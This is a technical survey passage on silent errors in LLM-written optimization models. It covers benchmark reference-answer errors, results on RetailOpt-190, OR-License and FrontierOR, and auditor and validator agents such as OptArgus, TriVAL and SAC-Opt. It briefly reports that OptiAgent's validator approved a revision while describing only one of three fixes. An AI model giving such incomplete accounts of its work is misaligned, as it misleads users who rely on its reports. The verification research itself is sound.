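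### Errors in the reference answers

A value match can also fail because the reference is wrong. Li and Hai found that the reference formulation and the published answer conflict in 18 of 207 NL4OPT problems, about 9%. In one problem, the formulation has an optimum of 5,625, but the published answer is 7,500. In four others, the published answer is about −100,000, apparently a placeholder, although the formulation has an ordinary finite optimum. These conflicts show that the benchmark is inconsistent, but someone has to read each problem to decide which part is wrong.

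Another 71 of the 207 published answers match the reference formulation only if its variables are restricted to whole numbers. A language model that reproduced the continuous formulation exactly would get no credit on those problems.

Other benchmarks have more faults. *OptiMind* (2025) reports errors in 50% of the test problems in IndustryOR and 41% of those in OptMATH, a benchmark of harder problems. Experts reviewed each benchmark four times over a month. In *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, 11 experts looked for errors, with at least three checking each one, and the error rate exceeded 15% in every benchmark except MAMO's easy set. These figures include missing data and ambiguous or contradictory descriptions as well as wrong answers, so they overstate how often only the reference value is wrong.

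Corrected benchmarks can still contain mistakes. *Solver-Informed RL* (2025), which introduced SIRL, reviewed and corrected IndustryOR, but *OptiMind* lists five remaining issues in the corrected version. Scoring rules also differ. *Solver-Informed RL* accepts a value only if it is within one part in a million of the reference, whereas MAMO allows one part in ten thousand. If a benchmark rounded 47.7778 to 47.78, an exact solution would pass under MAMO's rule and fail under that of *Solver-Informed RL*.

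### The chance of catching a random error

Zadorojniy and colleagues use agents to generate test suites for optimization models. They prove that, under their assumptions, if one constraint of a linear program is changed at random, the tests catch the change with probability at least d/m, where m is the number of constraints and d is the number binding at the original optimal plan.

A randomly chosen constraint is binding with probability d/m. The theorem assumes that changing a binding constraint makes the old optimal plan infeasible, and that the tests check whether the optimal plan or the optimal value has changed. The tests therefore catch every change to a binding constraint, so the probability of detection is at least d/m. Catching changes to slack constraints can only raise it.

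Suppose the plant, with its original profits of 120 and 90 dollars, can also get castings for at most 4 housings a day, which adds the constraint x ≤ 4. The best plan is still 2 housings and 6 brackets, so the two limits on hours are binding and the new constraint is slack. With d = 2 and m = 3, the bound is two thirds. The general form of the theorem also counts the two lower bounds of zero as constraints, which reduces the bound to two fifths.

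The bound is weak when a model has many more constraints than variables. At an ordinary corner of the feasible region, the number of binding constraints equals the number of variables, so a model with 20 variables and 200 constraints has a guaranteed detection rate of only 10%, although the actual rate could be higher.

The assumption about binding constraints holds when the limit gets tighter. If the assembly limit falls from 8 hours to 7, the old plan is infeasible and the best profit drops to 720 dollars. If the limit rises to 9 hours, the old plan remains feasible, so the assumption fails. The best plan becomes 1 housing and 8 brackets, with a profit of 840 dollars. A test that compares optimal values would catch this change, but a test that only checks whether the old plan is still feasible would miss it. Omitting a constraint is the extreme case of loosening it, so the assumption also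 fails for the plant's missing assembly limit.

The bound can fail even when the tester compares optimal values. Suppose the profits are 120 and 60 dollars. Each machine hour then earns 60 dollars whichever product it goes into, and every feasible plan that uses all 10 machine hours earns 600 dollars. If the solver returns 2 housings and 6 brackets, the assembly limit is binding, but an extra assembly hour would not increase the profit. A tester who loosened each of the three limits in turn by one unit would see the optimal value change only for the machine limit. That is one change in three, below the theorem's bound of two thirds.

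### What self-reflection repairs

In self-reflection, a language model reviews its previous attempt and the feedback on it before trying again. In a pilot experiment for *SemOPT*, a language model wrote programs for IndustryOR problems and had three rounds of self-reflection to correct its failures. It fixed 66.7% of the syntactic errors (crashes and infeasible models) but only 21.4% of the semantic errors.

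This difference is expected given the solver's inputs, since a semantic error produces no message about the fault. The language model could still fix some semantic errors by rereading the description, or simply by trying again.

Rereading can also spoil a correct model. Peran and colleagues report that language models sometimes switch between right and wrong formulations, or revise code that was already correct. In *SemOPT*'s main tests, which used the small model GPT-4.1 Nano, self-reflection raised accuracy on IndustryOR from 47.6% to 54.8%. But it lowered accuracy from 41.4% to 39.6% on MAMO's complex problems, and from 44.4% to 38.9% on ComplexOR, another set of difficult problems.

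## How often formulations run but are wrong

Recent language models usually get the right answer on the short word problems that make up most benchmarks. On longer problems whose rules affect one another, the same models can write code that nearly always runs but is rarely correct.

### A benchmark of interacting constraints

Lian and colleagues released RetailOpt-190 in February 2026 to test such problems. In each problem, a retailer must decide how much of each product to order, and when, at the lowest total cost. The basic scenario has three products, five distribution centres and 20 periods. Stock expires, storage and supply have limits, unmet demand carries a penalty, and a premium product can replace the basic one. The other 37 scenarios are variations on this one, for instance stopping production for five periods or requiring orders in packs of 100. Each of the 38 scenarios has five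 sets of numbers, making 190 problems.

The prompt contains a business narrative and all the data. An answer counts as correct if its value is within 0.01% of the value from a hand-written reference formulation, or within 1% for the 20 problems with lead times or restrictions on orders. The table compares the results with those on MAMO's complex problems, where the tolerance was 0.0001%. "Ran" means the solver returned a feasible solution.

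| Problems | Average prompt | Claude Opus 4.6: ran | Right value | DeepSeek-V3.2: ran | Right value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetailOpt-190 | 2,900 tokens | 72.1% | 22.6% | 91.1% | 0.5% |
| MAMO, complex | 459 tokens | 94.1% | 70.4% | 93.6% | 60.1% |

On RetailOpt-190, 173 of DeepSeek's programs ran, but only one returned the right value. Claude had 137 programs that ran and 43 that returned the right value. An execution check would therefore favour DeepSeek, although Claude gave far more correct answers. Three smaller models, with 32 billion parameters each, gave no correct answers, but almost none of their programs ran, so an execution check would catch nearly all their failures.

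One reason for the gap is that a problem with more rules gives a language model more chances to make a mistake. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each rule right, independently of the others, it would get all 3 rules right in a 3-rule problem 86% of the time, but all 20 in a 20-rule problem only 36% of the time. The rules in RetailOpt-190 also share variables, so one mistake can distort the whole plan.

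A formulation that tracks expiring stock can run and still be wrong. The reference formulation sorts stock by remaining life, moves unsold stock one step closer to expiry each period, and counts whatever is left at the last step as waste. If a program moves stock in the wrong direction, nothing expires. If it fails to set the older stock to zero at the start, the solver can meet demand with goods that nobody ordered or paid for, and the total cost falls to almost nothing. These errors can't occur in a one-period textbook problem, which has no opening stock or expiry dates. In pilot experiments, four leading models also reversed the direction of substitution about 35% of the time.

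The numbers in a problem also affect whether a mistake shows. Claude got the right value on 11 of 20 problems in the group closest to the basic scenario, but on only 1 of 30 where demand or supply changed sharply over time and none of 20 where storage or supply was tight. These groups differ from the basic scenario only in their data, and the same reference formulation solves them all. Claude probably did better near the basic scenario because many limits there are slack, so a program can get them wrong and still return the right value. Some of the 11 correct answers may therefore come from faulty models. But the comparison is not exact, because Claude wrote a new program for each problem.

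The benchmark may also count some reasonable models as wrong. Its prompts deliberately leave out boundary conditions and constraint equations, so the reference formulation reflects particular choices about such details. For example, it measures storage use before each period's sales and charges no holding cost on stock about to expire. A careful modeller could choose differently and get another value. Rounding explains little of the gap, since a 1% tolerance raises the scores only to 26.8% for Claude and 3.7% for DeepSeek. The 190 problems are also not independent, because a misreading of one scenario can recur in all five of its versions.

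### The errors that experts found

To find out what kind of mistake caused a wrong value, someone has to read the formal model. In a study by Li and colleagues, experts read 6,292 outputs from 13 language models and found errors in 2,084, about a third. An output can appear in more than one row of the table.

| Error family | Outputs affected | Share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 1,126 | 17.9% |
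| Implementation | 675 | 10.7% |
| Constraints | 571 | 9.1% |
| Objective | 92 | 1.5% |

The language models rarely got the objective wrong, perhaps because short problems usually state it in one sentence. Many of the variable errors probably involve whole numbers, which the experts judge strictly. Under a more lenient rule, the first row could show considerably fewer errors.

The implementation-error label excludes mistakes copied from the formulation, so the 675 programs with that label departed from their own formulations. An auditor that read only the description and the formulation would miss those departures.

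The proportions may not carry over to larger models. One small model, Qwen3-4b, produced 419 of the 2,084 faulty outputs. Of the 484 problems, 229 came from MAMO's easy set and only 10 from IndustryOR. The counts also combine programs that crashed with programs that ran. The 580 faulty outputs that returned the right value were silent errors, but the total number of silent errors could be much higher.

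Li and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because the problems were too easy for them and would have yielded too few errors to study. They expect these models to fail on harder problems, which are also much more expensive to have experts label.

### Projects from real clients

*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) is a harder test, of 11 models on 31 tasks from paid consulting projects worth 3.68 million dollars in total. Each model worked as an agent that could write and run code for up to 12 hours. It received the client's brief and data files, and could question a simulated client who knew business facts missing from the brief. A hidden program then checked the submitted plans against the client's rules and recalculated their value. The agent passed a task only if its plans were feasible in every test case.

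This check examines the plan itself, so it can catch errors without a reference value. For the plant, it would reject the plan of 10 brackets, but the same faulty model would pass whenever its plan happened to stay within the missing assembly limit. A model with an invented restriction would also pass, although its plan might be worth less than the expert's.

Over five attempts at each task, Grok 4.6 delivered feasible plans 88.4% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 84.5% and Claude Opus 5 77.4%. The weakest model, Tencent's Hy3, managed 45.2%. Every model's feasible plans averaged between 97% and 101% of the expert's quality, so the models fell short mainly because some deliveries failed the feasibility check. However, the failure rates are not rates of silent error, because a missing or malformed file also counts as a failure.

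Wang and colleagues had experts trace the errors in the agents' work to their origins. The leading kinds differed between models:

| Model | Main source of errors | Share of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | static constraints, such as capacity limits | 42.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | objectives and preferences, together with the treatment of uncertainty | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | implementation and delivery | 33.3% |

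Implementation errors were the largest category for only two of the 11 models. Most of the others had more trouble identifying the client's problem. Grok's high share of objective errors also contrasts with the few found in the short problems of Li and colleagues. A client may have several goals and an attitude to risk, which are harder to express than "maximize profit".

These percentages are shares of each model's errors, not of its attempts. One attempt can contain several errors, and the agent may correct some of them before it submits a plan. Grok had the highest pass rate, so its 69% may represent only a small number of errors.

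The agents could question the client at any time, but they asked 87% to 98% of their questions before writing any solver code. Later questions were more often followed by a confirmed fix. When Tencent's Hy4 preview had a complete plan that had not passed its own checks, about 71% of its questions helped resolve a specific problem. For questions asked before coding, the figure was 11% to 37%, depending on the model. This comparison favours late questions because many early ones only ask for a rule. Still, a plan that looks wrong is a good reason to go back to the client, and the agents seldom did so.

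For six bike-sharing tasks, experts had to read the code as well as check the plans. The client required a particular treatment of risk and uncertain demand, and a program can produce a feasible, valuable plan without applying that treatment.

### Large problems from the research literature

*FrontierOR* (2026) tests 12 models on 180 problems taken from operations research papers. The median large test case has about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints. Each model writes a complete program from a description in words and can repair runtime errors up to five times. The program must pass a small test case before it gets an hour for each of five large ones. A separate checker tests whether the solutions are feasible. To count in the last column of the table, a solution must also have a value no more than 1% worse than that of a reference program using Gurobi.

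| Model and release date | Ran on the small case | Feasible on large cases | Feasible and within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 99% | 69% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 99% | 58% | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | 99% | 44% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 93% | 34% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 81% | 9% | 8% |

The first three models are indistinguishable by whether their code runs, but Fable 5 produced good solutions almost twice as often as Qwen3.8-Max.

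Some of the failures are silent semantic errors. In one task, a power company must schedule generators that are all off at the start and can increase their output only gradually. Qwen3.8-Max limited the increase between periods but not the initial increase from zero, so its program started a generator at 167 units when the limit was 140.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake in a delivery problem by adding a restriction that was too strong. Its constraints required that if a vehicle travelled directly between two customers, each had to come before the other. This is impossible, so the program ruled out every direct trip between customers. It still returned a plan, but the plan cost 2,481 instead of 1,396. A feasibility check alone could have accepted this plan, since an unnecessary restriction does not make a plan break the real rules.

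A program with a correct formulation can still fail because it runs out of time, uses a poor search method or writes its output in the wrong format. To separate these failures from wrong formulations, *FrontierOR* gave five models the correct mathematical formulation for 50 of the tasks. Fable 5's share of good solutions rose from 50% to 60%, but GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 37% to 29%, and the average over the five models hardly changed. Wrong formulations therefore explain only part of the gap between how often programs run and how often they succeed on these tasks.

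Better feedback closed much of the gap. On the 50 hardest tasks, the best of three systems that repeatedly revise programs raised the share of feasible solutions from 65% to 96%. The system received a checker's report of which rules were broken on one large case, and was scored on four others. A company with a new problem usually doesn't have such a checker, because someone must work out all the rules correctly before writing one.

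### Fewer silent errors or fewer crashes

Stronger models make fewer errors of both kinds on the same tasks. In *FrontierOR*, 19% of Llama 4 Maverick's programs failed to run, compared with 1% of Fable 5's. Among programs that ran, the share that produced good solutions rose from about one in ten to six in ten. So nearly all of Fable 5's failures come from programs that run.

Fixing crashes can increase the number of silent errors. On RetailOpt-190, Lian and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 a more structured prompt, repaired its crashes and tested its formulations by changing the data. All 190 programs then ran, up from 137, and 59 returned the right value, up from 43. But the number that ran and returned a wrong value rose from 94 to 131. The share of running programs that returned a wrong value stayed at 69%.

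A larger model can be less faithful. In the study by Li and colleagues, the experts found errors in 46% of the outputs from Qwen3-32b, compared with 28% of those from the smaller Qwen3-8b. Even among outputs with the correct value, 24.5% of the larger model's contained errors, compared with 6.9% of the smaller model's.

Models with similar scores can also differ in how consistently they fail. In *OR-License*, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max passed 77% and 79% of their attempts. The reported variation between attempts implies that Opus 5 had mixed results on only three of the 31 tasks. It failed five or six others every time. Qwen3.8-Max had mixed results on 14 tasks. Rerunning a task and comparing the results could therefore expose many of Qwen's failures, but Opus 5 may repeat the same mistake on every attempt.

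## Auditor agents that check a formulation against the text

Unlike a solver, a language model can compare the description, the formulation and the code, and it needs no reference answer to do so. OptArgus, built by Li and colleagues, divides this comparison among several agents. The agents all run on the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2 in the main tests, and differ mainly in their prompts.

### An audit of the plant's model

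Suppose the plant's assembly limit is missing from both the formulation and the code. An agent called the conductor begins the audit by listing the quantities in the description, their units, the hard requirements and any softer preferences. For the plant, the hard requirements should include 8 assembly hours and 10 machine hours.

The conductor then chooses which specialists to call. OptArgus has four, one for each family in its taxonomy of errors: objectives, variables, constraints and implementation. The conductor should usually call only one or two. The plant's formulation is missing one of the two hour limits, so the conductor should call the constraint specialist. If it overlooks a specialist, a rescue step can still add one.

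The constraint specialist compares the rules in the text with the constraints in the formulation. For each suspected error, it records the affected part of the model, the error type, a support score between 0 and 1, the evidence and a suggested repair. It is told to give direct evidence from the text or the formulation, while the objective specialist is also told to include short quotations whenever possible. For the plant, a good record would include the quotation "the plant has 8 assembly hours a day", the fact that the formulation limits only machine hours, and a suggestion to add x + y ≤ 8.

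The error type is harder to determine, though either of two labels leads to the same repair. The specialist should use "Missing Capacity or Coverage Skeleton" only when a whole family of resource limits is absent, but the plant's model still has its machine limit. "Wrong Aggregation Level" covers a missing limit on total hours, but the specialist should prefer it only when the text clearly describes a combined total, and the plant's text has no word for one.

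The implementation specialist compares the code with the formulation, which it treats as correct. Here both lack the limit, so it should report nothing. If the limit were missing only from the code, the constraint specialist would have nothing to report, and the implementation specialist should report "Omitted Constraint Materialization". OptArgus could miss that error if neither the conductor nor the rescue step called the implementation specialist.

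Sometimes a finding depends on another specialist's subject, as when a constraint looks wrong because a variable lacks an index. The conductor can then ask for a second review, though this isn't necessary for the plant's error.

Next, OptArgus merges duplicate findings and removes those that only describe a consequence of another error. If a specialist had also reported that the plant's profit was too high, that finding should be removed, because the missing limit explains the high profit. A final judge selects from the remaining findings but cannot add new ones. Fixed rules rank them by support, severity, specificity, and agreement with the conductor's choice of specialists. Li and colleagues set these rules before the final tests and did not change them afterwards. If no findings remain, OptArgus reports nothing. Otherwise, a last agent turns the findings into a report for the user.

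### How many errors it finds

Li and colleagues compared OptArgus with a single agent that does the whole audit in one call, using the same language model and taxonomy. They tested both on three sets of formal models. The first contains 484 faithful models, which six experts cross-checked. The second contains 1,266 mutants of these models, each with one deliberate error. The third contains the 6,292 language-model outputs that experts had labelled.

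| Measure | Single agent | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful models with no finding | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Mutants with the right error family named first | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Mutants with the exact error type named first | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Average findings per mutant | 2.15 | 1.22 |
| F1 on the language models' outputs | 0.521 | 0.617 |

An auditor's false-positive rate is the share of faithful models that it flags. This rate was 51.7% for the single agent and 14.7% for OptArgus.

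On the mutants, OptArgus usually named the right family first, but it named the exact type first in only two cases out of five. A user can therefore expect it to point to the right part of the model more often than it gives the right diagnosis. A finding with a debatable label can still lead to the right repair, as it did in the plant example.

The F1 score in the last row combines missed errors and false alarms in one number:

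```
F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)
```

TP is the number of faulty outputs the auditor flags, FP the number of correct outputs it flags, and FN the number of faulty outputs it misses. An auditor that flagged all 6,292 outputs would score 0.50, because a third of them are faulty. The single agent scored 0.521, which is barely better.

F1 alone does not show an auditor's recall, the share of faulty models that it flags. A rough estimate is possible if each auditor flags the language models' correct outputs as often as it flagged the 484 faithful models. The scores then imply the following results for every 1,000 outputs:

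| Output | Single agent | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and flagged | 240 | 190 |
| Faulty but passed | 90 | 140 |
| Correct but flagged | 350 | 100 |
| Correct and passed | 320 | 570 |

By this estimate, the single agent has higher recall than OptArgus (72% compared with 58%), but OptArgus scores better because it raises far fewer false alarms. If OptArgus flags more of the language models' correct outputs than assumed here, its recall must also be higher to produce the same F1.

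An OptArgus report with no findings would reduce the chance that a model is faulty from about one in three to one in five. That helps a user decide which models to review first, but it does not justify using a model unchecked. A finding is more informative, since about two thirds of flagged models would be faulty.

### Specialists, written rules and the final ranking

Li and colleagues also tested OptArgus with parts removed. Without the final ranking step, it reported no errors for only 63.6% of faithful models and returned 2.62 findings per mutant. It listed the exact error type first for 34.1% of mutants, almost the same as the single agent. The F1 score fell less, to 0.591, so the specialists still helped separate faulty outputs from correct ones.

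The specialists also depend on long lists of written rules that explain when to use each label and when to report nothing. Without these rules, the F1 score for objective errors fell from 0.541 to 0.020, and OptArgus named the exact type first for only 22.8% of mutants and the right family for 56.9%. Both percentages are well below the single agent's, so dividing the work among four specialists was not enough to beat one agent.

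These rules also make the comparison less even than it looks, because the single agent has the full taxonomy but much shorter instructions. Some of the specialists' rules mention details like "at most 4 children" and "profit-per-bushel times yield", which seem to have been added in response to particular benchmark problems. If they were, OptArgus may do worse on unfamiliar problems.

Calling all four specialists every time raised the share of mutants with the right family named first from 76.7% to 78.8%, but did not improve the overall results on the language models' outputs. On the faithful models, it used about 72,000 tokens per audit, compared with 48,000 for the normal version, which called 1.9 specialists on average. Both versions took just under a minute. The normal version flagged nothing in 82.4% of the faithful models in this cost test and 85.3% in the main test, so differences of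 two or three points may be chance.

The choice of language model matters more. When both auditors ran on Qwen3-Max-Preview, OptArgus still had the higher F1 (0.598 vs. 0.495), but its false-positive rate rose to 27.3% and its advantage in naming the exact error type almost vanished (36.9% vs. 36.8%).

### Checking each stage as the model is built

OptArgus audits a finished model, so if the formulation is wrong, someone must correct it and then rewrite the code that depends on it. *TriVAL* instead checks the work at three stages, and the language model revises each result before the next stage begins.

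In the first stage, the language model turns the description into a specification that lists the facts, the ambiguities that could affect the formulation, and the reading chosen for each. A validator, which is another prompt to the language model, checks whether the facts are complete and the readings fit the text. For the plant, the specification should record both hour limits and could note that the text does not require whole units. The system resolves such questions from context and modelling conventions without asking the user, but a person can read the specification to see what it assumed.

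Four agents then each write a complete formulation, one focusing on parameters, one on variables, one on constraints and one on the objective. A selector picks one of the four, and a second validator checks it. A local fault, such as the plant's missing assembly limit, leads to a local correction. If the variables represent the wrong decisions, the four agents start again.

In the last stage, the system writes the code and repairs any crashes. A third validator compares the code with the formulation. If they differ, the code needs correcting. If they agree but the solver returns an abnormal status, the validator attributes the fault to the formulation and sends it back for revision.

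In one example from *TriVAL*, the formulation applied a capacity limit to the stock left at the end of each month instead of the stock just after purchases. Code that copied this formulation was infeasible, and the solver's status could not show why. The formulation validator found the misplaced limit.

The paper tests the system on NL4COP, a new set of 150 problems in areas such as routing, scheduling and packing. They cover 50 problem types, each at three levels of difficulty. The table gives the share of problems for which the system found the right value when it ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. The first figure is the best of five runs, and the others are ranges over five runs.

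| Validators used | Right value |
|---|---|
| All three | 87.3% |
| All except specification | 82.0–86.0% |
| All except code | 78.7–84.0% |
| All except formulation | 73.3–76.0% |
| None | 66.0–69.3% |

The full system scored 18 points higher than even the best run without validators. The formulation validator contributed most. Among the failed problems, constraint errors fell from 30 to 12 and variable errors from 12 to 6. Validation increased the text processed per problem from about 42,000 tokens to 63,000.

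Some of the gain may come from retrying, because each rejection gives the language model another attempt. The scores also rely on value matches, so they do not measure how many accepted formal models have hidden errors.

*TriVAL* also added its formulation and code validators to OR-LLM-Agent, an existing pipeline with a different design that writes a formulation, then writes code, then debugs it. Average accuracy rose from 52.0% to 70.2% on NL4COP and from 77.8% to 83.2% on IndustryOR, where there was less room to improve.

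*Canonical Intermediate Representation for LLM-based optimization problem formulation and code generation* (Lyu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also checks between stages, but more narrowly. One agent extracts the rules from the description and labels each one. A second matches the rules to templates for common kinds of constraint, and a third writes the formulation and code. The templates matter because a single rule may need several constraints, and the right constraints can depend on how the model represents time.

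A checker reviews each agent's output. It first looks for inconsistent data, such as a negative quantity or the wrong number of products. It then checks that every extracted rule has a template. Finally, it checks that every rule has at least one constraint in the formulation and that the code includes all the constraints. If the first agent extracted the plant's assembly rule, the checker should detect that the formulation has no constraint for it.

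But if the first agent had missed the rule, the later checks would have had nothing to compare. The published prompts also only have the agents check whether a constraint exists, so x + y ≤ 80 would pass just as x + y ≤ 8 would. Lyu and colleagues prove that every plan their model allows obeys the original rules, but the proof assumes that the templates express the rules exactly and that the system fills them in correctly.

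On 50 difficult problems, the system returned the right value 47.2% of the time with the checker and 41.6% without it, averaged over five runs, a difference of about three problems. With the checker, 83.2% of the programs ran, so 36% of all programs ran but returned a wrong value.

*OptiAgent* (Monteiro, Fagundes and colleagues, 2026), a third staged system, uses a validation agent that approves or rejects a formulation before any code is written. When it rejects one, it also names the agent that must fix the error, and it can send the work back at most three times.

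One example is a food factory that must train new workers. The validation agent rejected the formulation because it tracked the two-week training period incorrectly, used an undefined variable for the initial backlog, and charged the wrong overtime wage. When the agent approved the next version, it explained how the undefined variable had been fixed and said that no defects remained, but it did not discuss the other two corrections.

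OptiAgent scored 84.3% on IndustryOR with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, compared with 65.9% for a simpler pipeline using the same model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it did worse than the simpler pipeline on the textbook problems of the NLP4LP benchmark, scoring 76.1% to the pipeline's 81.8%. These results come from single runs, and Monteiro and colleagues leave isolating the effect of the feedback loops to later work.

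### What an auditor reads and what it may conclude

An auditor can find a mismatch only between things it has been given. OptArgus reads all three parts of a model, so it can tell whether an error began in the formulation or in the code. Monteiro and colleagues' validation prompt lists only the formulation as input, yet it tells the agent to check that the mathematics matches the description. If the agent received only the formulation, it could find an undefined variable, but it could not know about the plant's 8 assembly hours.

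*A2utoLPBench* (Ren, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives its critic the description, the program and the program's printed output. From these the critic can find the plant's missing limit, because the description mentions assembly hours and the program does not restrict them. The critic answers AGREE or DISAGREE with a short reason. If it disagrees, the language model writes a new program, and this can repeat for up to three rounds.

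When a critic wrongly objects to a correct program, the model that wrote it may replace it with an incorrect one. MiMo-V2.5 working alone solved 52 of 53 problems from NL4OPT. With a second copy of itself as critic, it solved 48, because the critic sometimes objected to correct code. With DeepSeek-V4 as critic, it solved all 53. A different model may also catch some errors that the model writing the code would miss.

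The critic helped more on harder problems. On 53 of MAMO's complex problems, MiMo solved 7 alone, 13 with itself as critic and 15 with DeepSeek as critic. With MiMo as critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 11 to 17, but GPT-5.4 fell from 8 to 7. GPT-5.4 corrected only two of the 14 answers the critic objected to. The models that offer extended reasoning ran without it, which may partly explain the low scores. Ren and colleagues estimate that the critic loop costs three to five times as much as a single attempt.

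Requiring an auditor to quote the description is one way to discourage weak objections. If OptArgus quotes the sentence that gives the plant 8 assembly hours, a reviewer can check it against the constraints in seconds. If it only says that the model "may be missing a capacity limit", the reviewer has to reread the whole description. An auditor can still quote accurately and draw the wrong conclusion, and Li and colleagues did not measure the effect of quoting on its own.

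Allowing the auditor to report nothing also reduces false alarms, but it makes the absence of a finding ambiguous. In OptArgus, it can mean that the specialists saw no error or that they suspected one but had too little evidence. For the plant's continuous variables, the variable specialist should not demand whole numbers merely because the text asks "how many", but it may do so if the items are indivisible, as housings are. If the clues conflict, it should report nothing, and the plant's manager would not learn that the question of whole units was still open. *TriVAL* lists ambiguities, so a user who reads them would learn this. However, after five rounds of validation at any stage, *TriVAL* goes on with the current result even if the validator still objects.

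An auditor must also accept formulations that look different but mean the same. OptArgus relies on a list of known cases for this. Its implementation specialist should accept a program that maximizes profit by minimizing negative profit, if the program restores the sign at the end. It should also accept a limit written as a variable's bound instead of a separate constraint. The constraint specialist should accept 0.65w − 0.35a ≤ 0 as a form of "at most 35% of the total", where w is the restricted quantity and a is the rest.

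The list cannot cover every reformulation. For example, no item on it covers the dual of the plant's problem, where the variables are prices for hours. The taxonomy also includes an error called "Wrong Unit or Scale Binding", so a specialist might flag a formulation that stated the plant's profits in another currency. The false-positive rate on the 484 faithful models may not reveal such problems, because experts wrote those models with standardised notation and units.

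The checker in Lyu and colleagues can accept more varied formulations because it only checks that each rule in the text has a constraint. For one vehicle-routing problem, the system wrote the limit on each vehicle's load in two different versions. One added up the deliveries assigned to the vehicle, and the other tracked the load from stop to stop. Both pass because they contain a constraint for the capacity rule, but a version with the wrong capacity would also pass.

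## Independent reconstructions and generated tests

A language model that audits a formulation may misread the description in the same way as the model that wrote it, and it will then approve the error. In the original wording of the plant's problem, the eight-hour shift can look like background information. If the first model reads it that way and leaves out the assembly limit, an auditor with the same reading will find nothing missing.

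### Correlated error

Suppose an author misreads 20 of every 100 descriptions, and an auditor working alone would also misread 20. Suppose too that the auditor catches every error except those on descriptions it misreads itself. If the two misread independently, they go wrong together on only 4 descriptions, and the auditor catches 16 of the author's 20 errors. More generally, if each misreads a share p of the descriptions, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both misread is

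```
p² + ρ × p(1 − p)
```

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 12 descriptions in 100, so the auditor catches 8 of the 20 errors. With ρ = 1 it catches none. The auditor reads 80% of the descriptions correctly in all three cases, so its accuracy alone does not show how useful it is as a check.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VERAS*, call such mistakes "correlated specification errors". In their example, an agent had to schedule 36 operations in rooms that shared a single robotic scope. Neither its program nor the checks it wrote for the schedule included the rule that two operations cannot use the scope at once. The schedule passed those checks but failed an independent evaluation.

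Models may also be especially likely to accept their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which of six models had written them. The study adjusted for how lenient each judge was overall and how convincing each answer was, and still found that models were more likely to accept wrong answers they had written themselves.

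This fits other evidence that language models are poor at correcting themselves. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) traces the finding to a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues (not the MAMO team), which documented models failing to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. The finding may not hold for every model, since newer methods such as SCoRe train models to correct themselves. But more capable models are not necessarily better at self-correction. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a 2026 paper by Li in which stronger models corrected a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones did.

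*Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 models as authors with 15 as judges, suggests a reason. Weak models' wrong answers often contradict themselves, which makes them easy for a judge to reject, while strong models tend to carry an early mistake through consistently. The plant's model without its assembly limit is also consistent, because its formulation, code and solution all agree.

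Using a different model as auditor should help, but perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models came from the same developer, shared a base architecture, or were both accurate overall.

### Translating the model back into words

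In back-translation, an agent describes in words what the finished model does, and another agent compares this with the original requirements. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *SAC-Opt*, apply it one requirement at a time:

1. An agent extracts the parameters, variables, constraints and objective from the description.
2. Fixed templates produce the code for parameters and variables, and an agent writes the code for each constraint and the objective.
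3. Another agent describes each of these pieces of code in a sentence.
4. A fourth agent answers YES or NO to whether this sentence is consistent with the extracted one.
5. After a NO, the system rewrites only that piece of code and checks again, for up to five rounds.

For the plant, step 1 should yield "assembly takes at most 8 hours a day". If the code contained x + y ≥ 8, step 3 should produce "at least 8 hours", and the mismatch would trigger a rewrite. But if step 1 missed the assembly rule, the code would omit it and no later step would check for it. The remaining sentences would all match, and the solver would return 10 brackets.

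Zhang, Kang and colleagues checked the extraction by hand on three difficult benchmarks and found errors in 8 of 171 problems. Most of the errors were in parameters or variables, and the constraints and objectives were almost always right. However, these problems are short, and there are more chances to miss a rule in a long client brief.

The reconstruction is also less independent than it looks, because the agent in step 3 receives the full description and the extracted sentence along with the code. Its instructions are to use the sentence only as a guide to structure and length, and to derive the content strictly from the code. An agent that has read "at most 8 hours" could still write 8 when the code contains 80.

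With GPT-4o, the correction loop raised accuracy from 50.5% to 63.8% on IndustryOR and from 63.8% to 79.6% on MAMO's complex problems, averaged over five runs. Extra attempts alone probably do not explain these gains. Rewriting pieces of code at random would break about as many correct ones as it fixed, so the comparisons must have identified faulty code more often than chance.

The comparison needs a language model because sentences with similar wording can have opposite meanings, as in "at most 8 hours" and "at least 8 hours." When a simpler program did the comparison by measuring how similar the two sentences were, accuracy on IndustryOR was only 52.9%, and the system made more than twice as many corrections.

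In *Opt-Verifier*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) hide the problem description from the agent that translates the formulation back. One agent reduces the description to an outline of the general problem type, the particular variant, and the constraints, including those the type implies. A second agent writes the formulation from the description and the outline. A third translates the formulation back into an outline, and a fourth compares the two outlines. For the plant's faulty formulation, the second outline should list a machine limit but no assembly limit.

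The outline can supply rules that the description leaves unstated. In one problem, the task is to maximize the flow of water through a network of nine reservoirs, from the first to the last. A language model given a plain prompt left out the rule that the water entering each intermediate reservoir must equal the water leaving it. The model included the rule once it had identified the task as a maximum-flow problem.

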